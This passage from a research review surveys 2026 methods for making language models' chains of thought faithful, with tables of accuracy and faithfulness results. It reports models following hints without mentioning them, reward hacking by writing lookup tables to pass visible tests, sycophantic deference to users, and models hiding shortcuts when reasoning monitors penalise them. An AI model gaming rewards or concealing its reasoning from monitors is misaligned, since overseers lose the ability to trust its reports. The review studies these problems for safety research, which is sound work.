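The fine-tuning used two kinds of cue. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with those two and five others, using a faulty reward that favoured cued wrong answers. They compared the method with no preparation before reinforcement learning and with training the model to ignore cues. The first three columns below cover the five cues left out of the fine-tuning. "Unmentioned cheating" is the share of all responses that followed a cue without acknowledging it.

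| Preparation | Cue acknowledged, before reinforcement learning | Cue acknowledged, after | Unmentioned cheating, after | Accuracy without cues, before | Accuracy without cues, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% | 73% | 65% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% | 71% | 60% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 70% | 63% |

All three models learned to follow the cues almost every time, so verbalisation fine-tuning made the cheating visible without preventing it. Compared with the unprepared model, it lowered accuracy by 3 points before reinforcement learning and about 2 points after. Turpin and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't affect performance after reinforcement learning. If they measured accuracy on all 1,000 test questions, each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to distinguish a small loss from none.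 The faulty reward lowered accuracy much more, by 8 points in the unprepared model.

The 94% rate needs some qualification because the reinforcement learning included the five cues that the fine-tuning left out. When the researchers also left three cues out of the reinforcement learning, the model acknowledged those cues 74% of the time. By the end of training, it acknowledged a cue almost every time, whether or not the cue had affected its answer. Its statements also became less informative. Early on, it often named the answer it would otherwise have given, but later statements were more like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C."

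### Counterfactual simulation training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first would do in a different situation. In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last doughnut and adds that they think the answer is no.

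The model answers the question both with and without the user's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the opinion, along with the reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the version without it. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful reasoning $r^+$ more likely and the unfaithful reasoning $r^-$ less likely:

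$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that go with each piece of reasoning, and $R$ weights each example by whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.4, so unfaithful examples count for less. They repeat the process for up to six rounds.

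Training made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b disclose its deference to the user in its reasoning but did not reduce that deference. Before training, the model answered no to the doughnut question and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it still answered no, but its reasoning called the act inconsiderate, stated that it would normally answer yes, and added that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

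On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, the method raised the simulator's score by 31 to 48 points. This score is the square root of the measure that Xiong and colleagues used, so the gains aren't directly comparable. On the logic questions, the share of influential cues that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Task accuracy was usually 1 to 2 points lower after training. The training didn't reward correct answers, and Hase and Potts suspect that adding such a reward would easily reduce the drop in accuracy, but they didn't test this.

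The loss of accuracy is small for such a large gain in acknowledgement. In 2023, factored decomposition lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. But it also made answers depend more on the written steps, which counterfactual simulation training isn't designed to do. The model could reach "no" before it writes anything about the doughnut and still produce text that lets a simulator predict its behaviour.

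Hase and Potts also found that their method raised the simulator's score by 27 points, while verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. Larger models gained more. On cues left out of training, Qwen3-4B rose from 35% to 61%, and the much larger Qwen3-235B rose from 35% to 70%.

The gains depended on how the question was changed. For cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. When a model wrote more varied changes, such as asking the same question about a different mixture, the simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. Training on one kind of change didn't carry over to the other.

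### What the reward encourages

Both methods train a model to mention an influence, regardless of how it responds to that influence. Penalising the mention can make the model less likely to disclose it. Turpin and colleagues warn against training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning, because Baker and colleagues had shown that enough of this pressure teaches models to hide their cheating instead of stopping it. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a case in which training accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without a mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

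Rewards can also target whether a model relies on its stated reasoning, instead of what it acknowledges. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* proposes adding rewards for reasoning that changes the answer and is sufficient to reach it. Basu and Chakraborty propose deleting a random step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. This could teach a model to fail whenever its text is incomplete, rather than to reason through each step. Their trial used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 math problems. They report only each method's average reward, and the rewards differed between methods, so the trial doesn't show how accuracy or faithfulness changed. Other 2026 methods keep the reward and change how the model learns from it.

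Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, describe a general form for training of this kind:

$$\max_\theta \; \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]\Big].$$

In their notation, $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training goal, such as giving correct answers, and $\phi$ scores whether the model's responses to related questions are consistent with each other or with its account of its own behaviour. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. They recommend keeping both terms, because a model trained only on $\phi$ could score well by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. They call the effect on capability an open empirical question.

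### Instructing a model to report hints

Researchers can also prompt a model to acknowledge hints, without any training. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the main experiment, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time under an ordinary prompt. They mentioned it 100% of the time when the prompt told them to look for hints and state whether they would follow them.

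The instruction had serious side effects in smaller follow-up experiments. When the questions contained no hint, Mehta's test still recorded the models as reporting one in 68.2% of cases. When the questions did contain a hint, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the rate at which the models chose the hinted answer from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent. The instruction also asked the models to decide whether to follow the hint, which may have made following it seem legitimate.

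The reported rate of false reports may be much too high. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", with no human check, so a reply of "I notice no hints" could count as a false report. The evidence for the accuracy loss is stronger. With about 220 trials per condition, the 15.9-point loss is roughly 3.5 standard errors, although different conditions may have used questions of different difficulty. But every question in that comparison had a misleading hint, so the result doesn't show how the instruction would affect accuracy on ordinary questions.

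A model can learn to acknowledge cues while making few false reports. After verbalisation fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, the model correctly did not report a new cue in 97% of cases where the cue hadn't changed its answer. The fine-tuning data included such cases. Counterfactual simulation training also penalises reasoning that wrongly credits a cue. By contrast, Mehta's instruction only asked the models to look for hints, and they received no feedback when they reported one that wasn't there.

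## 2026: Blocking the direct path from question to answer

Rewards for honest reasoning change what a model writes, but the model can still read the question when it answers. In 2026, two groups restricted that direct path. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) changed which parts of a model's computation reinforcement learning can adjust, and found no loss of accuracy on ordinary math problems. CASE, a method from Wang and colleagues, hides the question from the model while it writes its answer, and was about as accurate as plain fine-tuning. In the same experiments, FRODO lost either no accuracy or about four points, depending on the baseline.

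### Three requirements for faithful reasoning

Jia and colleagues write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer. They want information to travel from $P$ to $C$ to $A$, with no shortcut from $P$ to $A$. This gives three requirements:

$$\text{sufficiency: } H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}, \qquad \text{completeness: } I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad \text{necessity: } A \text{ depends causally on } C.$$

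$H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading only the reasoning. In the Huhulian problem, reasoning that ends in 7.2% leaves almost none. A bare reminder to be careful with percentages leaves all five options open, which is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. $I(P; A \mid C)$ is the information the prompt adds about the answer once the reasoning is known. If the reasoning arrives at 7.2% but the model answers 24% because a professor suggested it, the prompt contains information about the answer that the reasoning doesn't. Necessity means that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

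Reasoning can meet all three requirements and still mislead a reader. For example, the professor's suggestion can make the model misread the problem, even though the stated reasoning never mentions the professor. The framework addresses reasoning that the model ignores when it answers, but it can miss reasoning that is biased.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues ask a separate model to predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two requirements, they mainly use gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change in each token's input would affect the answer. If $g_t$ is the size of that effect for token $t$, then

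$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

If the prompt's tokens add up to 30, the reasoning's to 60 and the answer's to 10, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A lower Grad-DE and a higher Grad-Nec count as more faithful. Because both measures use sums over tokens, a longer chain of thought gets a larger share even if each of its tokens matters no more than before.

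The evidence that these scores track faithfulness is thin because it comes from only two models, which a meaningless score would rank correctly half the time. The researchers compared the models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time, according to four judge models. The entropy and gradient scores ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, while a necessity score based on removing the reasoning incorrectly ranked it as less faithful.

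### Four changes to a training step

Jia and colleagues use outcome-based reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's solutions, and the model then processes them again so that training can update it. All four of their methods change only this update step, not the solutions or the rewards.

The **update mask** stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update. In a transformer, a softmax function turns each token's attention scores for earlier tokens into weights. If an answer token's scores are 2 for one prompt token and 1 for one reasoning token, the weights are 73% and 27%. The mask sets the prompt token's score to minus infinity, so the weights become 0% and 100%. The drawback is that the update doesn't match the conditions under which the model wrote the solution, when it had access to the prompt.

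The **gradient mask** avoids the mismatch. The weights stay at 73% and 27%, but the training signal can't pass back through the link between answer and prompt, so the update doesn't directly strengthen that link.

**CoT Gradient** restricts which tokens may change the model. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the inputs to a layer, $\mathbf{W}$ its weights, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant, and $\mathbf{m}$ a mask that is 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere. The layer computes

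$$\mathbf{Y} = (\mathbf{X} \odot \mathbf{m})\mathbf{W} + (\mathbf{X} \odot (1 - \mathbf{m}))\,\text{sg}(\mathbf{W}) + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\text{sg}$ tells the training algorithm to treat $\mathbf{W}$ as fixed. The output is the same as usual, but only the computation at reasoning tokens contributes to the change in $\mathbf{W}$. A model can therefore earn more reward only through changes that work at those tokens. The separation isn't complete, because the model uses the same weights when it writes its answer.

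**FACT**, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to perform well despite the disturbance. This makes fragile cues in the prompt less useful. It is the least targeted of the four, since the disturbance affects the reasoning tokens as well as the answer.

The two masks take a lot of compute because they don't work with the fast attention software that most training relies on. Jia and colleagues couldn't use them in their largest math experiment, where responses could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

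### Arithmetic, code and competition math

The arithmetic experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Every problem came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and rarely mentioned them. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, the same as if it had always copied the professor. Most of the altered methods also levelled off near 75%. CoT Gradient did substantially better than the other methods on problems where the guess was wrong.

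All four methods made the hinted number appear in the reasoning much more often. This only loosely tests disclosure, because correct working contains the same number whenever the professor is right. In a more convincing test, the researchers changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how far each change shifted the answer. Under ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the reasoning had a similar or larger effect, while FACT improved less evenly.

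In the code experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix faulty programs and earned rewards for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs, even though the one published prompt includes an instruction not to. With the 4B model, the pass rate on visible tests approached 100% for every method, while accuracy on hidden tests levelled off around 32%. The reasoning almost never contained the lookup table after ordinary training or with the gradient mask. The table appeared there much more often with the other three methods, most consistently with CoT Gradient.

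The reasoning didn't necessarily become a better explanation. In the published example, the model trained with CoT Gradient wrote that the code failed on certain inputs, announced a corrected version, and then wrote the lookup table in its reasoning, still describing the change as a bug fix. The final code also contains the table, so a reviewer could have caught the cheat there.

Neither experiment is a good test of how much these methods reduce accuracy. Both offer a shortcut that models learn to exploit under most of the methods, so a method that damaged the model's real ability might still level off at the same accuracy.

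The third experiment is better suited to the question. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of 17,000 math problems, using either ordinary reinforcement learning or CoT Gradient. On 1,000 other problems, CoT Gradient matched ordinary training's accuracy throughout. The baseline is the right one because both methods used the same model, data and rewards. With 1,000 problems, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of up to about two points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

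When the researchers added wrong hints to these problems, both models followed them about equally often. Ordinary training made the model steadily less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed. With CoT Gradient, the explicit acknowledgement rate held steady, which is the real gain. The rate of "implicit" acknowledgement settled around 0.9, but that is unimpressive if "implicit" again means that the hinted number appears in the reasoning, because a response that follows a hint will contain that number whenever the reasoning states the answer.

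The work above treats the chain of thought as one block, while Liu and colleagues look at the links between its steps. They split the information each step takes from earlier text into $D_2$, from the steps that logically support it, and $D_1$, from anywhere else. The unfaithful share is $D_1 / (D_1 + D_2)$. They too report that training can improve this kind of faithfulness without lowering accuracy, in their case with fine-tuning on math and multi-step questions.

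### CASE's training data and mask

CASE combines fine-tuning with a mask that stays on when the model is in use. The training data has four parts, shown here with the Huhulian problem:

| Dataset | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Tokens that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Correct | 7.2% | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Original | Leads to 24% | 24% | Answer only |
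| Biased question | Original, plus an MIT professor's belief that it is 24% | Correct | 7.2% | Answer only |
| Empty question | Answer options only | Correct | 7.2% | Answer only |

Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer, with a prime for an altered version. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(r, a \mid q) - \log p(a' \mid q, r') - \log p(a \mid q', r) - \log p(a \mid \varnothing, r).$$

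The second term works like FRODO's counterfactual loss. The last two teach the model to keep its answer when the question changes or disappears but the reasoning stays the same. These three losses leave out the reasoning, so the model never learns to write the false reasoning itself.

After training, the model reads the question normally while it reasons. When it starts its answer, a mask sets its attention to the question's tokens to zero. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible. On true-or-false tasks, the model needs access to the statement it is judging, so the mask hides only 80% of the question's tokens.

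Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 500 questions per task. They compared CASE with FRODO, with FoCus (which fine-tunes on reasoning organised around the conditions stated in the problem), and with a setting they label DUᶜ. The CASE paper lists DUᶜ among methods for improving faithfulness, but Ley and colleagues had defined it as fine-tuning on every chain of thought that reached the right answer, with no selection for faithfulness. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training examples for all the methods.

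The last column is the geometric mean of four scores: the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning, the truncation score, the share of answers that change with counterfactual reasoning, and the share of answers that stay the same when only the question changes.

| Model and task | Untuned | Plain fine-tuning | FoCus | FRODO | CASE | Faithfulness, untuned → CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
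| Llama, ARC-Easy | 92.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 81.4% | 94.4% | 0.165 → 0.646 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 86.2% | 88.2% | 83.2% | 81.4% | 86.8% | 0.297 → 0.650 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 60.8% | 69.8% | 67.8% | 71.8% | 76.6% | 0.543 → 0.723 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 45.0% | 49.2% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 52.8% | 0.563 → 0.700 |
| Qwen, ARC-Easy | 96.4% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 96.6% | 0.279 → 0.637 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 90.8% | 0.332 → 0.611 |
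| Qwen, StrategyQA | 74.0% | 79.6% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 78.2% | 0.598 → 0.700 |
| Qwen, LogiQA | 52.0% | 56.4% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 54.6% | 0.542 → 0.708 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Easy | 85.6% | 89.4% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 0.401 → 0.674 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 72.8% | 75.2% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 0.467 → 0.688 |
| DeepSeek, StrategyQA | 60.8% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 0.631 → 0.727 |
| DeepSeek, LogiQA | 26.0% | 43.2% | 34.2% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 0.692 → 0.759 |

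### One set of results, two baselines

Averaging each accuracy column gives a different verdict on FRODO depending on what it is compared with:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Against the untuned model, in points | Against plain fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 70.3% | – | −4.2 |
| FoCus | 69.8% | −0.5 | −4.7 |
| FRODO | 70.4% | +0.1 | −4.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.5% | +4.2 | – |
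| CASE | 74.9% | +4.6 | +0.4 |

Models trained with FRODO are no less accurate than the untuned models, but they score 4.1 points lower than models given ordinary fine-tuning on correct chains of thought. The second comparison better shows the effect of FRODO's objectives, because anyone with the data and computing power to train with FRODO could use plain fine-tuning instead. Each average covers 6,000 answers, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. The 4.1-point loss is much larger than that, while CASE's 0.4-point lead is smaller.

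The near-zero average against the untuned models also combines large gains and large losses. FRODO's effect ranges from −10.8 points for Llama on ARC-Easy to +15.6 for the DeepSeek model on LogiQA. The DeepSeek gain is weak evidence for FRODO because the untuned model scored 26.0% on four-option questions, barely above guessing, and plain fine-tuning raised its score by 17.2 points. Without the 15.6-point gain, FRODO would lower accuracy by 1.3 points on average.

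In 2024, FRODO beat a similar fine-tuned baseline by about five points, but with a much smaller model. The retest also kept the baselines' original training settings, which may not suit larger models, and trained each method with one random seed. So it shows that FRODO's gains don't carry over automatically, but not that FRODO's objectives must lower accuracy.

Models trained with FRODO did even worse on tasks they hadn't been trained on. After FRODO training on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, Qwen's score on ARC-Easy fell from 96.4% to 67.4%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 85.6% to 56.2%. Average accuracy over all six transfer tests was 73.3% with FRODO, 85.9% without tuning, 86.3% with plain fine-tuning and 86.1% with CASE. Wang and colleagues write that most methods stayed close to the untuned model, which is true of all except FRODO.

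FRODO's accuracy losses did not always come with more faithful reasoning, either. On StrategyQA, counterfactual reasoning changed at least 96% of the tuned models' answers, compared with 61% to 73% for the untuned models. But replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 29% to 44% of the tuned models' answers, compared with 71% to 93% for the untuned models. FRODO had trained the models to follow whatever reasoning they received, but they needed it less than before.

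### The accuracy cost of the mask

The researchers also ran the trained models with the mask off. Each cell shows accuracy without the mask and then with it:

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 → 94.4% | 88.8 → 86.8% | 71.8 → 76.6% | 53.8 → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.8 → 96.6% | 92.4 → 90.8% | 76.6 → 78.2% | 55.6 → 54.6% |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 89.8 → 87.4% | 74.8 → 74.8% | 64.0 → 62.8% | 40.2 → 42.8% |

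For Llama, the mask lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 on ARC-Easy. Accuracy fell in eight of the 12 settings and rose in three, but the average change was only −0.05 points. With 500 questions, most of the individual changes could be due to chance.

The largest gain, 4.8 points for Llama on StrategyQA, is probably an overestimate. Wang and colleagues tested Llama on StrategyQA with 0% to 100% of the question hidden, in steps of ten. Accuracy moved up and down between 71.2% and 76.6%, and they chose to hide 80%, which gave the highest accuracy. The average over the ten masked versions is 73.6%, a gain of 1.8 points. CASE's small lead over plain fine-tuning also depends on the Llama result on StrategyQA. Without it, CASE would be behind by 0.15 points on average.

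The mask lowered some models' accuracy more when they hadn't had the training. The untuned DeepSeek model lost 4.8 points on ARC-Easy and 6.2 on ARC-Challenge, but the average loss without training was only 0.9 points across all 12 settings. These models can evidently write reasoning from which they can recover the answer without rereading the question.

### What the faithfulness scores leave out

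CASE's high scores on the filler and truncation tests come mostly from the mask. The mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question, so when dots replace the reasoning, the model has little besides the answer options to base its answer on. Its answer will then usually change, regardless of what it learned in training. On ARC-Easy, the mask alone raised the untuned Llama's combined score from 0.165 to 0.627. Training alone raised it to 0.217, and the two together raised it to 0.646.

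On true-or-false questions, the filler test may be measuring failure to answer. A model guessing between two options should repeat its earlier answer about half the time, but with CASE, replacing the reasoning with filler changed 99.8% of Qwen's answers on StrategyQA. The model either switched to the other option almost every time or, more plausibly, often gave no usable answer, which the formula counts as a change. Untuned Qwen already scored 92.6% on this test, so the mask didn't create the problem.

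The mask makes the answer depend on the reasoning tokens, but it doesn't reveal when the model computed that answer. On an easy science question, the model may compute the answer immediately, include it in the reasoning, and then copy it from there. With the mask off, the CASE-trained Llama gave the same answer on 92% of ARC-Easy questions when dots replaced its reasoning. It could usually reach its answer without the reasoning, so much of that reasoning may be post-hoc.

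Information about the question can also reach the answer despite the mask. As a model writes its reasoning, it uses the question to compute an internal state for every token, which it then stores. When it writes "0.24" in the Huhulian problem, the state behind those characters can also hold the professor's suggestion or the final answer. The answer tokens can read these states, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mask doesn't remove what the states contain. *KV-PRM* (2026) proves, under an assumption about how models represent concepts, that such states can hold far more information per token than the text does.

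There is evidence that these states hold the answer early. In the DeepSeek-R1 tests described earlier, Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the activations came to reveal the answer than the text did. The gap was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on graduate science questions. ARC's school science questions are probably closer to the recall questions. Being able to read an answer from these states doesn't prove that the model has already decided on it, a point made in the title of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026). But a mask that leaves the states visible can't rule out that it has.

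Training with a mask could even encourage this kind of leak. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) describes a nearly identical mask with the opposite purpose. Later tokens can't attend to the prompt but can attend to a few special tokens placed after it, so training forces the model to compress the prompt into the states of those tokens. The update mask gives reasoning tokens the same role as those special tokens. CASE should be less prone to this leak because it adds its mask only after training.

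CASE's results give a rough measure of the leak. The researchers kept the reasoning text fixed and changed the question. If the answer depended only on the text, it would stay the same apart from random variation. On the two ARC sets, at most 4.4% of answers changed, so there seems to be little leakage there. On LogiQA, between 7.4% and 18.0% changed. For Llama on StrategyQA, with the whole question hidden from the answer tokens, 65% changed. Random sampling and unusable answers may account for part of that, but the model was 71.4% accurate on the original questions, so its answers weren't mostly noise.

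A stricter method deletes the question and has the model answer from the written reasoning alone. When Wang and colleagues tried this with their trained Llama, accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with the mask on ARC-Easy and 1.2 points lower on ARC-Challenge. They attribute the mask's advantage to the internal states it preserves. If they are right, part of CASE's accuracy comes from information that a reader of the reasoning can't see. They also report better faithfulness scores for the mask, but these are hard to accept because changing the question reportedly altered 20% of the answers on ARC-Easy even after the question had been deleted. This suggests that the question was still present in those tests.

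In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to work this way from the start. The model writes its reasoning, then answers without seeing the question. Its reward depends on how much more likely the correct answer is given its reasoning than given an untrained model's reasoning. The baseline has nearly the same training but can still see the question when it answers.

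| Task | Untrained | Question visible | Question deleted | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | −1.3 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 13.2 |
| SVAMP (math word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 1.0 |

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, with nearly all of the loss on MMLU and GSM8K. But corrupting the reasoning generally lowered the correct answer's probability more than it did in the baseline. Other models, including the much older GPT-2, could also use the reasoning, so at least some of the useful information was in ordinary words. The design doesn't prevent post-hoc reasoning, because a model that already has the answer can write it down before it loses access to the question.

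None of the models trained in these three papers has more than 12 billion parameters. In the code experiment, Jia and colleagues found the same pattern of disclosure at 12 billion as at 4 billion, but they tested ordinary math accuracy only at 7 billion. A larger model can answer more questions before it writes anything, and hiding the question afterwards doesn't change that.

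## Whether the cost is inherent or comes from the tasks and tests

Deleting the question before a model answers lowered accuracy on some tasks and left it unchanged on others. One argument from information theory is that training might never remove the loss, because the reasoning may leave out something the model needs to answer. The opposing argument is that most measured losses come from easy tasks, unsuitable baselines, or faithfulness scores that correlate with accuracy. Each argument fits some of the results, and deciding between them is hard because faithfulness tests don't all measure the same thing.

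### The limit on answering from the reasoning alone

Imagine one predictor that reads only the reasoning $R$, and another that also reads the question $Q$. The predictor that reads both can always ignore the question, so the best predictor of that kind must be at least as accurate as the best one that reads only the reasoning. If $Y$ is the correct answer,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y \mid R)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y \mid Q, R)\big].$$

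The two sides are equal only if the reasoning carries everything in the question that would change the best guess. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for information instead of accuracy. If a system computes an intermediate result $T$ from its input $X$, and produces its output $\hat{Y}$ from $T$ alone, then

$$I(\hat{Y};Y) \le I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

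Each stage can lose information about the correct answer but can't add any. A chain of thought can play the part of $T$.

Jia and colleagues' completeness condition concerns the model's own answer rather than the correct one, although it looks similar. A model that always answers "B" meets the condition perfectly because its answer never depends on the question.

To see how much accuracy might be lost, suppose all the questions are yes-or-no and the reasoning leaves out a decisive fact 10% of the time. Suppose also that, in those cases, a reader who can go back to the question is right 80% of the time, while a reader who has only the reasoning is right only 50% of the time.

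| Reasoning text | Share of texts | Reader of question and reasoning | Reader of reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the decisive fact | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Leaves it out | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| All texts | 100% | 89% | 86% |

The overall accuracy loss is the share of incomplete texts times the accuracy lost on them, or 0.10 × (80 − 50) = 3 points, so halving that share would halve the loss. If incomplete texts also lowered accuracy by 30 points for Viteri and colleagues' model, its 13.2-point loss on MMLU would mean that 44% of its texts left out something decisive. That seems high, so the model may also have used complete reasoning poorly.

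Omissions like these do occur. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) checked by hand 50 of Llama 3.1 8B's responses on each of six tasks. On the logic puzzles of PrOntoQA, 17 of the 50 had wrong reasoning but a right answer. On ProofWriter there were seven, and on the math and common-sense tasks no more than one each. In one example, the reasoning left out the statements that Gary is quiet and that round, quiet things are not blue. Using a gradient-based measure of influence, Li and colleagues found that statements missing from the reasoning often strongly influenced the answer.

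If the model had followed its wrong reasoning in all 17 PrOntoQA cases, its accuracy would have fallen from 88% to 54%. Some of those 17 correct answers were probably lucky, since coin flips would give about 11 or 12 right answers for the 23 responses with wrong reasoning. Still, a method that simply cut the model off from the question could have lowered accuracy substantially here.

Li and colleagues tried to put the missing facts into the reasoning instead. After the model drafts an answer, their method finds the statements that influenced it most and adds them to the prompt as hints. The model then writes new reasoning several times, and a weighted vote decides the final answer. Accuracy rose from 59.2% with an ordinary chain of thought to 63.0% on ProofWriter, and from 86.8% to 95.0% on PrOntoQA. Ordinary majority voting is a fairer baseline because it also draws several samples, and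 it scored 60.6% and 93.2%. The remaining gains of 2.4 and 1.8 points could be due to chance, since the tests had only 500 and 400 questions. So restoring the facts didn't lower accuracy, but the evidence that it raised accuracy is weak.

### From ideal predictors to trained models

The inequality compares the best possible predictors, which have unlimited computing power. Such a predictor would have no use for a chain of thought, because a model's reasoning contains nothing about the correct answer that the predictor couldn't work out from the question. Trained models can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so they do benefit from written steps. The inequality doesn't account for this benefit, which is the main reason for writing the steps.

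A trained model can also do worse when it is given more information. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, factored decomposition was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought, even though most of its model calls had less information. An ideal predictor would have learned how often suggestions are wrong and weighted them accordingly. Current methods may be far below the limit, so it doesn't rule out a method that is both more faithful and more accurate than they are.

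For questions in plain text, a model can also avoid the limit by copying the question into its reasoning. No information is then missing, so accuracy need not fall. But this brings the shortcut back, since the model can answer from the copied question and ignore the steps around it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. When the reasoning has room for the answer, the model could solve an easy question while reading it and simply store the answer in its reasoning, so their method relies on questions being too hard for that.

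Longer reasoning can include more of the relevant facts, and training can teach a model which ones to include, but these may not be enough for an image, because a model can't copy an image into words. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) describes a method that looks for false descriptions of an image in a model's reasoning and has the model rewrite them. The model corrected most of them in one attempt and over 90% within three, and its final answers became more accurate. It probably lacked the visual knowledge to correct the rest. Those cases don't demonstrate an inherent cost, because a model that can't recognise something in an image gains little from looking at the image again when it answers. There would be an inherent cost only if the model could use a detail that it couldn't describe, such as the exact look of a face.

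Tacit knowledge could have a similar effect on text. On HellaSwag, the task of choosing how a passage continues, Lanham and colleagues' largest model was less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The model may have relied on patterns in how passages usually continue that it couldn't write out as steps. Copying the passage into the reasoning would satisfy the information argument, but it wouldn't explain the choice to a reader.

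### How tasks, baselines and scores could create the cost

The accuracy loss may come partly from the choice of tasks. If a model can answer a question directly, extra reasoning steps can add little accuracy, and each can introduce a mistake. The loss from factored decomposition was measured on four sets of multiple-choice questions on which the model scored 79.7% without writing any reasoning. FRODO's largest loss against an untuned model was on ARC-Easy, which is easier still.

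Li and colleagues' results support this. They sorted questions into five difficulty levels by how often models answered them correctly without reasoning. Chain of thought helped a lot on the hardest levels but barely helped on the easiest, where it sometimes lowered accuracy. Part of this pattern comes from the sorting, since accuracy can hardly fall on questions that models almost always get wrong. But the pattern agrees with the broader finding that chain of thought helps mainly with math and formal logic.

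A loss of accuracy on easy questions affects anyone who asks them, but a system could avoid it by answering those questions directly, without presenting any reasoning as the source of the answer. The artifact argument is that such losses poorly predict the losses on harder problems, where a model needs its reasoning steps.

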